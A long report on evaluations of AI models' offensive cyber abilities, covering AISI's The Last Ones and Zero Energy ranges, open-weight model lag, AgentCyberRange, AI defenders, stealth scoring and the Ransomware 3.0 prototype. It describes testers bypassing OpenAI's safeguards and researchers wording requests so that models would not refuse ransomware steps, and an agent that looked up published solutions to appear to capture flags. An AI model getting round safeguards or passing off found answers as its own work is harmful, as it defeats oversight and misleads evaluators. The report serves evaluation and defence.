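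On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI argued that the sceptics had often compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview's early checkpoint, which was similar, while Anthropic's partners had received the stronger April version. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to show a difference.

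The index mostly measures the ability to write an attack for a known flaw. Epoch AI thought the evidence on finding new flaws was much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model usage to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in exploitation was real and that the model's advantage in discovery came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

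Epoch AI's review cannot serve as an independent check on AISI's ranges, because the average step count on The Last Ones is one of the scores in the index and contributed noticeably to Mythos Preview's lead. On that range, the claim that the April version beats GPT-5.5 rests on six completions against three, and ten attempts are too few to settle that comparison. XBOW, a security firm that tested Mythos Preview with ten experts, called it "a major advance" but found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money, The Decoder reported. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on the question after critics had called his explainer video alarmist.

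The absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but little more. Epoch AI was writing within weeks of the release, and OpenAI's safeguards may have deterred some misuse. However, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a method that bypassed those safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

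Restricting a model may only delay the spread of its capabilities. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier, and a full-length attempt cost about $46, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the larger jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule. If they do repeat it, nobody will be able to withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

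### The missing defences

The Last Ones is an easier target than many real networks. It has a planted route, so there is always something for a persistent agent to find, while the same persistence on a well-kept network might produce only failed logins. It also has no active defender, so failed attempts only use up the agent's tokens.

AISI accepted these objections in its first post on Mythos Preview. It concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network, and it could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. Even this narrower conclusion is serious for ransomware, because gangs can choose their victims and an agent that works only on badly protected networks may be enough for them. AISI advised organisations to take basic precautions by installing updates, controlling access and keeping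 logs.

The objections limit how long the range stays useful. AISI expected undefended ranges to stop distinguishing the strongest models, and its later range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

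## Zero Energy: a hardened network with no planted way in

Zero Energy is the hardest of the ranges that AISI built after models began to complete The Last Ones. On 1 December 2026, AISI published the first results, in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every run they completed. The network has no planted route, so the results largely answer the objection that agents in the earlier ranges were only finding weaknesses someone had left for them. They do not answer the objection about defenders, because nobody was watching the network during the runs.

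### The network and its defences

The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a network with separate parts for office work, systems management, and research and development. Each of the three parts is its own *forest* in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. A forest has its own administrators, so an intruder who takes over the office part does not automatically control the research part. Administrators do sensitive work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and automated security software protects the machines.

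AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. In its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning that the designers worked out likely attacks in advance and built defences against them.

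Zero Energy had no planted route, but one could still exist, because any network this complex probably contains weaknesses that its builders overlooked. The builders of The Last Ones could list the 32 steps of the attack before any agent tried it. Zero Energy's builders had no such list and could not be sure that an attack was possible.

### Scoring without a known solution

A range like this needs a clear definition of success, which its builders can write without knowing how anyone would achieve it. AISI gave the agents a single goal, administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network. As proof, an agent had to recover a secret belonging to the built-in administrator account there. The secret works like a CTF flag, except that an agent has to get through a whole network to reach it. The builders control the account, so they can check an answer whatever route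 the agent took.

Without planned steps, testers can't score an agent by counting the steps it completes. An agent that stops one move short of the goal gets the same zero as one that never leaves its starting machine, unless the testers read both logs and judge how far each got. A zero is also ambiguous because the network might be impossible to break into. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the Astra models succeeded, so AISI knew that Sol had missed a route that existed.

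Unintended shortcuts are also harder to notice on Zero Energy than on The Last Ones, where testers can compare an agent's path with the planned one. Zero Energy has no planned path, so a shortcut looks like any other solution until someone studies what the agent did. The network turned out to contain such a shortcut.

### Results and costs

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
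| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, both about a third of the median.

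Twelve runs is a small sample, but a perfect score narrows the range of plausible solve rates more than three successes in ten do. The 95% interval, calculated by the same exact method as before, is 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone attacking this network could therefore expect to succeed most of the time without many retries. These intervals apply only to this network, since all the runs were against it.

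Every run succeeded, so the cost per success is the average cost of a run, and the median is a fair guide to that average. Mythos Preview's successes on The Last Ones, an easier range, cost up to about $1,400 each by the rough estimate given earlier. At $168, the model usage costs less than the $439 that criminals pay on average for access to a company. The price of computing would not deter many ransomware affiliates, though getting past OpenAI's safeguards would add to the cost.

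The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. With a cap of 70 million, at least half of its runs would have failed unless the agent had used fewer tokens. Such limits may partly explain Sol's failures, and AISI acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### Five months of building, five hours of solving

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported the five months of construction alongside the fastest solving time. Some coverage went further and presented the model as having done in five hours what took people five months. As Thesis9 pointed out, this compares building a test with passing it. The builders had to design the network, install it and protect it against every attack they could think of, while the agent needed only one attack that worked. A fair comparison would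 time skilled human attackers on the same network and use the model's median time of 15.4 hours instead of its best run.

AISI estimated in February that the length of task the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a range takes five months to build, the best models will be able to handle tasks about twice as long by the time it is finished. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote after the results, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. It cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so the two results can't be used to calculate a rate of progress.

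### What counts as research

AISI was struck by how the agents got in, reporting that both Astra models carried out original, experimental security research. On a range with a planted route, an agent can often succeed by recognising a known weakness and applying a known technique. On Zero Energy, the models studied how a protected service behaved, formed a hypothesis about where it might fail, and designed an experiment to test it. They combined what they learned from different systems, and when a tool didn't work, they repaired it or built another. The work drew on cryptography, the internal workings of operating systems and the analysis of network protocols, the rules by which machines communicate.

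AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, probably in part because they didn't require it. An agent that can follow a planted route has no reason to spend hours on experiments, so the lack of such experiments in old logs is weak evidence of what older models could have done.

Ability seems to have changed as well, since Sol failed on the same network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an independent evaluation by Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on single tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85% for Sol, and 100% on simulated network attacks, against 94%. These gaps are too small to explain the Zero Energy results by themselves. If the network had required finding and exploiting ten vulnerabilities in a row, with an 85% chance of success at each, Sol would still have finished about one run in five. Zero Energy's obstacles were probably harder than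 Irregular's single tasks, and those tasks may understate GPT-6 Astra's advantage because it reached the maximum score.

Models had already found unknown flaws outside ranges, as Mythos Preview did in curl. On Zero Energy, the agents made their discoveries during a long attack and used them to continue it. This matters for misuse because defenders rely heavily on knowing attackers' usual techniques. It is also relevant to OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cyber risk, because its definition of that level includes novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

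### A foothold by mistake

AISI had meant the agents to start outside the company's protected systems and first break into its externally reachable machines. A configuration error in the range's router let them skip this stage. They could reach internal services directly from their starting machine, including the servers that control accounts, but they still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as a position of assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

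The runs therefore show what the models could do after entry, but not whether they could have got in from the internet. The perfect solve rates might have been lower if the outer barrier had worked. The error matters less for ransomware because affiliates can buy a foothold, which often includes a working login that the agents lacked. The Last Ones also starts the agent with a network connection and no password, so the error left the two ranges with fairly similar starting points.

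The next version of Zero Energy will test the two stages separately, with one test starting outside the network and the other from an existing foothold. The present result cannot show whether models would succeed from the foothold but fail from outside. If they do, companies would have good reason to concentrate on their outer defences.

### Which limits made the task easier

The router error was one of several artificial conditions, and some of the others made the task harder.

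| Condition | Probable effect on the agent's task |
|---|---|
| Direct access to internal services | Easier, because the agent did not have to break in from outside |
| No security team responding | Easier, because nobody investigated alarms or cut the agent off |
| A Windows protection for stored credentials switched off | Easier; AISI disabled it because it worked badly on simulated machines |
| Software updates from before September 2026 | Easier, if later updates closed flaws that the agents could use |
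| A single, narrow goal | Easier, because the agent did not have to steal files, keep its access or cause damage |
| No internet access | Harder, because the agent could not look things up or download tools |
| No person steering the agent | Harder than for a criminal who can correct its mistakes |
| A small network with no cloud systems, real users or neglected old machines | Mixed, with less to search but fewer ways in |

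The most important thing missing from Zero Energy is probably a security team. Its automated controls could block some actions, but no person or AI system investigated their reports, as one would in a test with an active defender. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for an alert team to notice and intervene, although an attack begun on a Friday evening could be over by Saturday morning. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks, practically the same as Sol's 51%, so greater skill at hiding does not appear to explain why GPT-6 Astra solved a range that Sol could not.

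The lack of real users is harder to assess. Nobody in the simulation could fall for a phishing message, reuse a password or leave a document full of credentials on a shared drive, and these are common ways into real companies. But a large company also has thousands of machines and accounts, and an agent might waste much of its budget exploring them. Zorz also quotes AISI's warning that "a fully on-premises network is unusual today", since most organisations use cloud services to manage logins. The result may overstate or understate how well an agent would do against such organisations.

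Switching off the safeguards affects who could repeat the attack, but it did not weaken the network. Constantin reported that the GPT-6.2 Astra runs took place between 10 and 13 November, before the model's release. OpenAI then launched it with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want broader help with cybersecurity, so an ordinary user of the public version should not expect the same help. The test still matters because people may find a way round the safeguards, as AISI's testers have done with earlier models.

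AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Passing a test shows the least a model can do under the test's conditions, and it might go further with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human partner. The perfect scores strengthen this point, because a range that a model always solves cannot measure the upper limit of its ability. But the floor applies only to the simulated network, and success against a company with a security team could well be lower. AISI also did not measure uplift.

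Irregular's FrontierCyber tests give a further reason for caution. On real systems, GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result if "hardened" means different things in the two tests. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, but it had one protection disabled, somewhat old software and an accidental opening. It can still be a useful test because many real companies are in a worse state.

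### An open-weight model on the newer ranges

A week after the Zero Energy results, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The two performed about equally on three new ranges, all with stronger security than The Last Ones. Neither completed Zero Energy.

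One of the ranges, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance. Its machines are up to date and run real-time antivirus software, and its builders disabled weaker login methods. Kimi K3.1 Pro took over the network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With only ten attempts each, a difference of one success is too small to show which model is better. Their similar performance on the other ranges makes the claim of rough equality credible.

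*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cost of about $42 per successful run. If failed attempts cost about the same, an attacker would spend around $140 for each network taken over, including the failed attempts.

Both models used the same scaffold and had no internet access. AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but tested Kimi as released, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. The usual caveat about tests without safeguards, that ordinary users may not get the same behaviour, therefore does not apply to Kimi.

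Moonshot had tried to limit this risk by cutting hacking data before publishing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. AISI's result suggests that this was not enough to keep the model well behind the closed models of June. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill and the ability to follow a long plan, which a developer cannot remove without making the model worse at ordinary work.

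### How long the lag lasts

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The new comparison fits that estimate, with a lag of four or five months. Mythos 5 came out in June, Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Kimi's weights in November. In discussing GLM-5.2, AISI had questioned whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that closed models made in the spring. At least one now has, after about the expected delay.

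Freely available models can improve quickly even if they stay equally far behind the leading ones. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that a joint British and American assessment in July gave the earlier Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top US models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark on which models write complete attacks for flaws they are given. Those percentages cannot be compared directly with results on ranges, but within a few months Kimi K3's successor was matching a leading model from June.

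For misuse, the lag is the period when a new capability exists mainly behind a developer's safeguards. While a model is closed, its developer can refuse requests, monitor accounts, ban users and improve the filters when someone gets past them. Those controls stop being effective once an equally capable open-weight model is released. Defenders have until then to fix the vulnerabilities that closed models have exposed.

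If the lag stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will match the GPT-6.2 Astra of mid-November 2026 between about March and June 2027. This projection is rough because it assumes that the skill at original research seen on Zero Energy will spread as quickly as earlier skills did, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could solve that range. The NCSC, working from a lag of four to six months, also expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027.

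Attackers already use open models. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a clear rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because of freely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks it observed exploited familiar weaknesses and were easy to detect, so they were much simpler than what the Astra models did on Zero Energy. The lag is one plausible reason for this difference.

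### The NCSC's response

The NCSC published its reaction, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the same day as the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the main points. The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time. The agency did not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

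The NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. It advises organisations to disconnect from the internet whatever does not need to be there, update the rest within hours instead of days, and replace old internet-facing systems they cannot update or monitor. It also recommends stronger logins, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents. Prioritising internet-facing systems is sensible because the agents succeeded once they could reach the internal systems, although Zero Energy's router error left the outer barrier untested.

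## Open test ranges and automated defenders

Zero Energy and The Last Ones are private ranges, so outside researchers cannot repeat the tests, and neither has an active defender. In 2026, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published a set of test networks that anyone can download. The same year, a team led by the security firm Alias Robotics placed an AI defender in networks that an AI attacker was trying to take over. RAND, a US research organisation, has called for this kind of test.

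### A public benchmark in two parts

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents separately on breaking in and on spreading through a network. The first part contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, including WordPress. Of the flaws, 56 were already public, the team planted 36, and 18 were zero-days, which the software's makers did not know about. The agent receives only a web address. It has to find the vulnerable pages, some of which appear only after it logs in or places an order, and submit a working demonstration of each flaw. A program then checks that the demonstration has a real effect, such as reading a random value from the database, and that it targets the right page.

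The second part has eight networks with 156 machines. Only 43 of them lie on the intended attack paths, and the rest are decoys or supporting machines. The agent proves that it controls a machine by leaving a marker file there, in a protected folder if the task requires administrator rights. The two parts overlap slightly because the agent must break into an exposed machine before it can spread, so a low score in the second part may also reflect trouble with that first break-in.

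Six models made three attempts at each of three levels of help. With no hints, the agent had only a starting address. With full hints, the prompt also gave the vulnerable pages and types of flaw in the first part, or the network's layout and specific weaknesses in the second. The table shows average success over the three attempts.

| Model | Web flaws, no hints | Web flaws, full hints | Networks, no hints | Networks, full hints |
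|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 13.0% |

The web scores count flaws and the network scores count compromised machines, so the two are not comparable. The web score also understates how often an attacker could get in, since one suitable flaw is enough. Across its three attempts without hints, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 flaws, in 12 of the 15 applications, although some flaws in the set would not give an attacker control of a server. Only 17 of the 31 turned up in more than one attempt.

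The hints help show where the agents struggled. When the prompt listed the vulnerable pages, GPT-5.5's web score doubled to 32%, but also naming the type of flaw added only one more point. In the networks, a map of the layout made almost no difference, while a list of specific weaknesses raised its score to 46%. Agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable flaw. In one network, they took over a company wiki but failed to search it properly for the passwords they needed next.

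These scores look low compared with those on The Last Ones and Zero Energy, partly because Liu and colleagues stopped each attempt after two hours. The fastest successful run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. The averages also exclude 12 network runs in which Opus 4.7 refused to continue, so they overstate what an ordinary user would have got from the model. The benchmark leaves out attacks on Windows domains, which were central to Zero Energy.

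### What publication gains and costs

Liu and colleagues published the tasks and the grading software, so another laboratory can test a new model under the same conditions or look for mistakes in the grading. With a private range, outsiders have to rely on the testers to report their own errors, as AISI did with the faulty router in Zero Energy. Publishing the logs is a partial substitute. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) released the complete logs of agents attempting lateral movement in a Windows network, so others can check whether the AI judge marked each step correctly.

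Publishing a test range also makes it easier for a model to pass without solving the tasks itself. Solutions may enter its training data, or an agent with internet access may look them up during the test. The AgentCyberRange agents had internet access so they could install tools. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), the Alias Robotics study, describes this problem on a commercial practice network. The agent appeared to have captured 19 of 27 flags, but it had found published solutions online, and the researchers could verify only 14. The problem is especially serious for the 18 zero-days in AgentCyberRange, because once their details are public, finding them no longer shows that a model can discover unknown flaws.

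Liu and colleagues reported the zero-days to the developers before including them, and in some cases waited for a fix, so the individual flaws probably help attackers less than the test networks do. Realistic networks with automatic grading can also be used to train a model to attack by trial and error. Few criminal gangs could afford to train a large model this way, but a company that publishes open-weight models could, and criminals could then use the result. The same networks help developers of defensive tools. The Fudan team works on both tests and agents. According to CGAIG, an AI governance centre at the university, the team's agent came second in August 2026 on a public leaderboard for reproducing software flaws.

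The alternative is to keep ranges private. SpecterOps, which built AISI's ranges, sells dozens of ready-made scenarios for testing AI. A sensible compromise would be to publish some networks so that others can check the method, and keep similar ones private for scoring. A model that did much better on the public networks would probably have seen the answers.

### An AI defender in the network

Publishing a test range also lets other researchers extend it. Carnegie Mellon had published MHBench, the set of networks built for the Incalmo study, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could add their own defender to two of its networks for the Alias Robotics experiment. They also used two private, more complex networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military and government clients.

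Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every contest, because the other models the team tried were much weaker at attacking. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics. The defender could block connections, stop programs, change passwords and isolate machines. In its strongest position it had administrator access to the whole network, and on the CYBER RANGES networks it started 30 minutes before the attacker.

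| Network | Defender | Attacker's result undefended | Attacker's result defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Equifax copy, 6 machines | On one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| Small Equifax copy, 6 machines | Covering every machine | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| Company network, 30 machines | On one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| Company network, 30 machines | Covering every machine | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
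| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 |
| Two linked organisations | Either model | Full takeover | No machines |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise this as a reduction in attackers' success to between 0% and 55%. The upper figure comes from the technology company, where the attacker took six machines instead of 11. That range excludes the runs with a defender on only one machine, in which the attacker took at least 60% of the flags. It also excludes the run in which alias2-mini defended the technology company and the attacker took as many machines as it had without a defender.

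The zeros on MHBench are also less impressive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable, which would presumably have stopped the company's business too. MHBench networks depend on planted routes, and a defender with administrator access everywhere can close those routes within minutes. These runs mainly show that securing a weak network works when it's done before an intruder gets far. This cost as little as $1.31 for all 30 machines, but a fixed script might have worked equally well.

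The CYBER RANGES tests allow only a rough comparison between defended and undefended networks. At the technology company, the attacker had two undefended sessions and took only six machines in the first, partly because some workstations crashed. The reported improvement compares the better of these sessions with a single defended one. The increase in time from about four hours to 12 is more encouraging, though the attacker still took control of the company's Windows domain. On the network of two organisations, the full takeover took about 48 hours over five sessions, whereas the defended runs ended after seven hours or less. The attacker took three machines in about four hours in an early undefended session and none in the defended runs, which suggests some benefit. However, each defender was tested only once. By the exact method used earlier, a single failure is compatible with a true solve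 rate anywhere from 0% to 97.5%.

Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in these results. Its paper, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, promotes alias2-mini to defence ministries and investors as "military-grade defense", and CYBER RANGES, whose staff co-wrote it, sells the kind of exercise the paper recommends. Yet the paper declares no competing interests. It does describe alias2-mini's failures in detail, including a mistake that locked the model out of its own machine after four hours.

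### Measuring a contested attack

When a defender is present, the number of machines an attacker takes over is no longer an adequate score. Testers also need to record when the defender first noticed the attack and when, if ever, it stopped the attacker's progress. These are the times for the CYBER RANGES networks, measured from the start of the attack.

| Network | Defender | First detection | Containment |
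|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | Never |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | Never |
| Two linked organisations | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Two linked organisations | alias2-mini | Never | Never |

Fast detection was of little use without a good response. At the technology company, alias2-mini detected suspicious connections more than 80 minutes before the attacker took control of the Windows domain, but did not change the passwords that the attacker was using. Opus 4.6 changed them but left the factory password on the monitoring system, and the attacker read the new passwords in that system's logs. A failed attack does not prove that the defender did anything useful. On the network of two organisations, alias2-mini monitored the wrong part, but existing protections such as strong passwords kept the attacker out.

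Detection also depends on how much *noise* the attacker makes, meaning activity a defender could notice. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it still set off thousands of alerts, and they acknowledge that this probably made their defenders look better than they were. Some of the AgentCyberRange networks included a simulated defender and decoy services that raise an alarm when touched. Agents repeatedly triggered the decoys, but they could adapt when antivirus software removed their files.

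*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) proposes scoring this by dividing successful attempts into those that stay discreet and those that give the attacker away, so the two rates add up to the ordinary solve rate. Eight models made five attempts at each of 14 tasks, and none solved the tasks discreetly in more than 54% of its attempts. The prompt did not ask for stealth, so the results show how models behave by default. Other language models judged the attempts, with no comparison against human testers or real detection software. Some of the scoring rules concern professional conduct that a ransomware gang would ignore, such as not deleting a client's data. Irregular tests evasion as a separate skill.

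Whether an agent's activity is detected can depend on the monitoring system, so reports of stealth scores need to name that system as well as the model. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test of an autonomous agent in a copy of the institute's own cloud platform, with the same defences as the real one. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, but a more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials.

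An active defender also makes persistence worth testing, because an intruder who loses access may have prepared another way back. Liu and colleagues restart some machines during the attack to see whether the agent can keep or recover its access. On the Alias Robotics network of two organisations, the attacker spent about six hours trying to get round the block and failed, but it had never controlled a machine there, so this did not test whether it could return after eviction. To test that, researchers would let the agent establish itself, remove it, and measure whether and how quickly it came back. The test would also need to run long enough to show whether the eviction lasted, since some of the Opus defender's firewall rules would have disappeared when the machines restarted.

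Tests need to vary the defender's skill as well as the attacker's. *The Cyber Autonomy Arena* (Singer, Adiga and colleagues, 2026) proposes a leaderboard that sets attack systems against defence systems. Testing every attacker against every defender would show whether an attacker is strong in general or merely does well against one opponent. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such tests will stay difficult as models improve, because defenders will improve too. This helps testers compare the two sides but makes progress harder to track. If attackers and defenders improve equally, the solve rate may not change, even though the newer attacker could easily defeat last year's defences. Testers would need to keep some older defenders unchanged for comparison.

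### Human security teams

A good defender also has to keep the organisation running, and *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) included this in its scoring. The range had 37 machines and simulated users doing ordinary work. An automated attacker operated for two hours while the defender could shut down or isolate machines, and each such action counted against the defender's score. A simple rule-based defender blocked the attacker effectively but disrupted a lot of legitimate work because it acted on every alert. Defenders trained by trial and error generally did better. Five people with experience of analysing logs had the best overall score, mainly because they were better at recognising false alarms.

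Neither the attacker nor the automated defenders in that study were language models, so the result does not show that people would beat Opus 4.6. Five people in a two-hour exercise are also not a typical security team. But the study does show why stopping an attacker is not the same as defending a company well. The Alias Robotics scores did not penalize cutting off legitimate users.

Human teams also face conditions that the AI defenders did not. They rarely have half an hour's notice of an attack, may need permission to shut down a server, and have to cover nights and weekends. But they can call a colleague to ask about a strange login, and may know from experience what normal activity looks like. It is unclear which of these differences matters most against an attacker that works continuously.

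Organisations also vary widely. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, reports on two simulated attacks by the US cyber security agency that ended very differently. The agency found that teams working in isolation, too many separate technologies and poor visibility into cloud systems seriously hindered the detection of attacks. An AI defender with administrator access and a complete map of the network avoids most of these problems, so the Alias Robotics results cannot be used to adjust the Zero Energy scores downward. To find out how often GPT-6.2 Astra would get past human defenders, testers would have to put several real security teams on the network without telling them when the attack will start.

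## Ransomware 3.0: a test of the extortion stages

The tests described so far mostly stop when the agent has taken over the network or copied out some marked files. A ransomware gang still has to work out which files matter to the victim, steal or encrypt them, and write a demand. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) at New York University tested whether open-weight models could handle these later stages. Their prototype carries written instructions for a language model instead of ready-made attack code, and the model writes the code during the attack. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. The results date from August 2025, and much stronger open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, have appeared since.

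### Four phases on three machines

In the reconnaissance phase, the model identifies the machine it is on and lists the user's files. In the leverage phase, it picks out files that look sensitive and tries to read them. In the launch phase, it chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy those files, then writes code to do it. In the notification phase, it writes a ransom note based on what it found. If a piece of code fails, the model receives the result and tries again. An ordinary program written by the researchers moves the attack from one phase to the next, so the model makes fewer decisions than an agent on a cyber range.

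The researchers ran the prototype on a personal computer, a company server and an embedded controller (a small computer of the kind that runs factory equipment). They put 200 to 500 files on each machine, including ten sensitive ones. The personal computer had files such as a tax return and a list of passwords, the server had employee records and access keys, and the controller had firmware and safety settings. They prepared ten sets of files for each machine, so each percentage below is based on about ten runs. Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, by the exact method used earlier.

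### Completion and accuracy

This table shows how often each model completed each task, in the order personal computer, server, controller.

| Task | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the machine | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 90%, 90% |
| List the files | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Pick sensitive files | 100%, 90%, 100% | 70%, 70%, 70% |
| Read their contents | 20%, 10%, 40% | 90%, 100%, 90% |
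| Choose an attack | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Steal, encrypt or destroy | 70%, 90%, 100% | 50%, 80%, 90% |
| Write the note | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

The last attack row covers theft on the personal computer, encryption on the server and destruction on the controller, because the models almost always chose those attacks. The researchers had decided in advance which choice was correct for each machine. Destroying files leaves the attacker nothing to sell back, so the controller runs tested sabotage more than extortion.

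A second set of measures counts files instead of runs.

| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all files found | 99%, 98%, 98% | 99%, 98%, 98% |
| Share of the ten sensitive files picked out | 83%, 78%, 48% | 78%, 72%, 38% |
| Share of chosen files successfully attacked | 91%, 98%, 100% | 86%, 90%, 93% |

The two tables are inconsistent. Raz and colleagues say that a model had to find all ten sensitive files to complete the picking task, and they report that the larger model completed it in every controller run. But that model found only 48% of the sensitive files in those runs. The completion rates must therefore be based on a looser standard, and the file counts are the better measure of what the models could do.

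Even the file counts are a lenient measure. They include the sensitive files a model found but not the harmless ones it flagged, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. Many of the sensitive files also had names that revealed their contents, such as one labelled as a list of the family's social security numbers. The models did much worse on the controller, where the important files were often technical settings whose names gave no sign of their value. Real companies keep plenty of sensitive material in files with uninformative names, so the scores for the personal computer and server may overstate how well the models would do in ordinary use.

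The iTnews article *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* made the results look even better by reporting that the models correctly flagged 63% to 96% of sensitive files. The 63% is the smaller model's average for identifying sensitive files, but the 96% is the larger model's average for attacking files it had already chosen. The larger model identified 69% of the sensitive files on average.

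### Refusals, faulty encryption and ransom notes

The larger model often refused to read the files it had picked, which was its main weakness. It completed that task in only about seven of its 30 runs, so it could have completed every task in at most about seven. The smaller model was worse at choosing files but refused less often, and by the same reasoning it could have completed every task in at most 19 runs. The researchers used no special technique to overcome refusals. They worded each request to look legitimate and never gave either model the plan for the whole attack.

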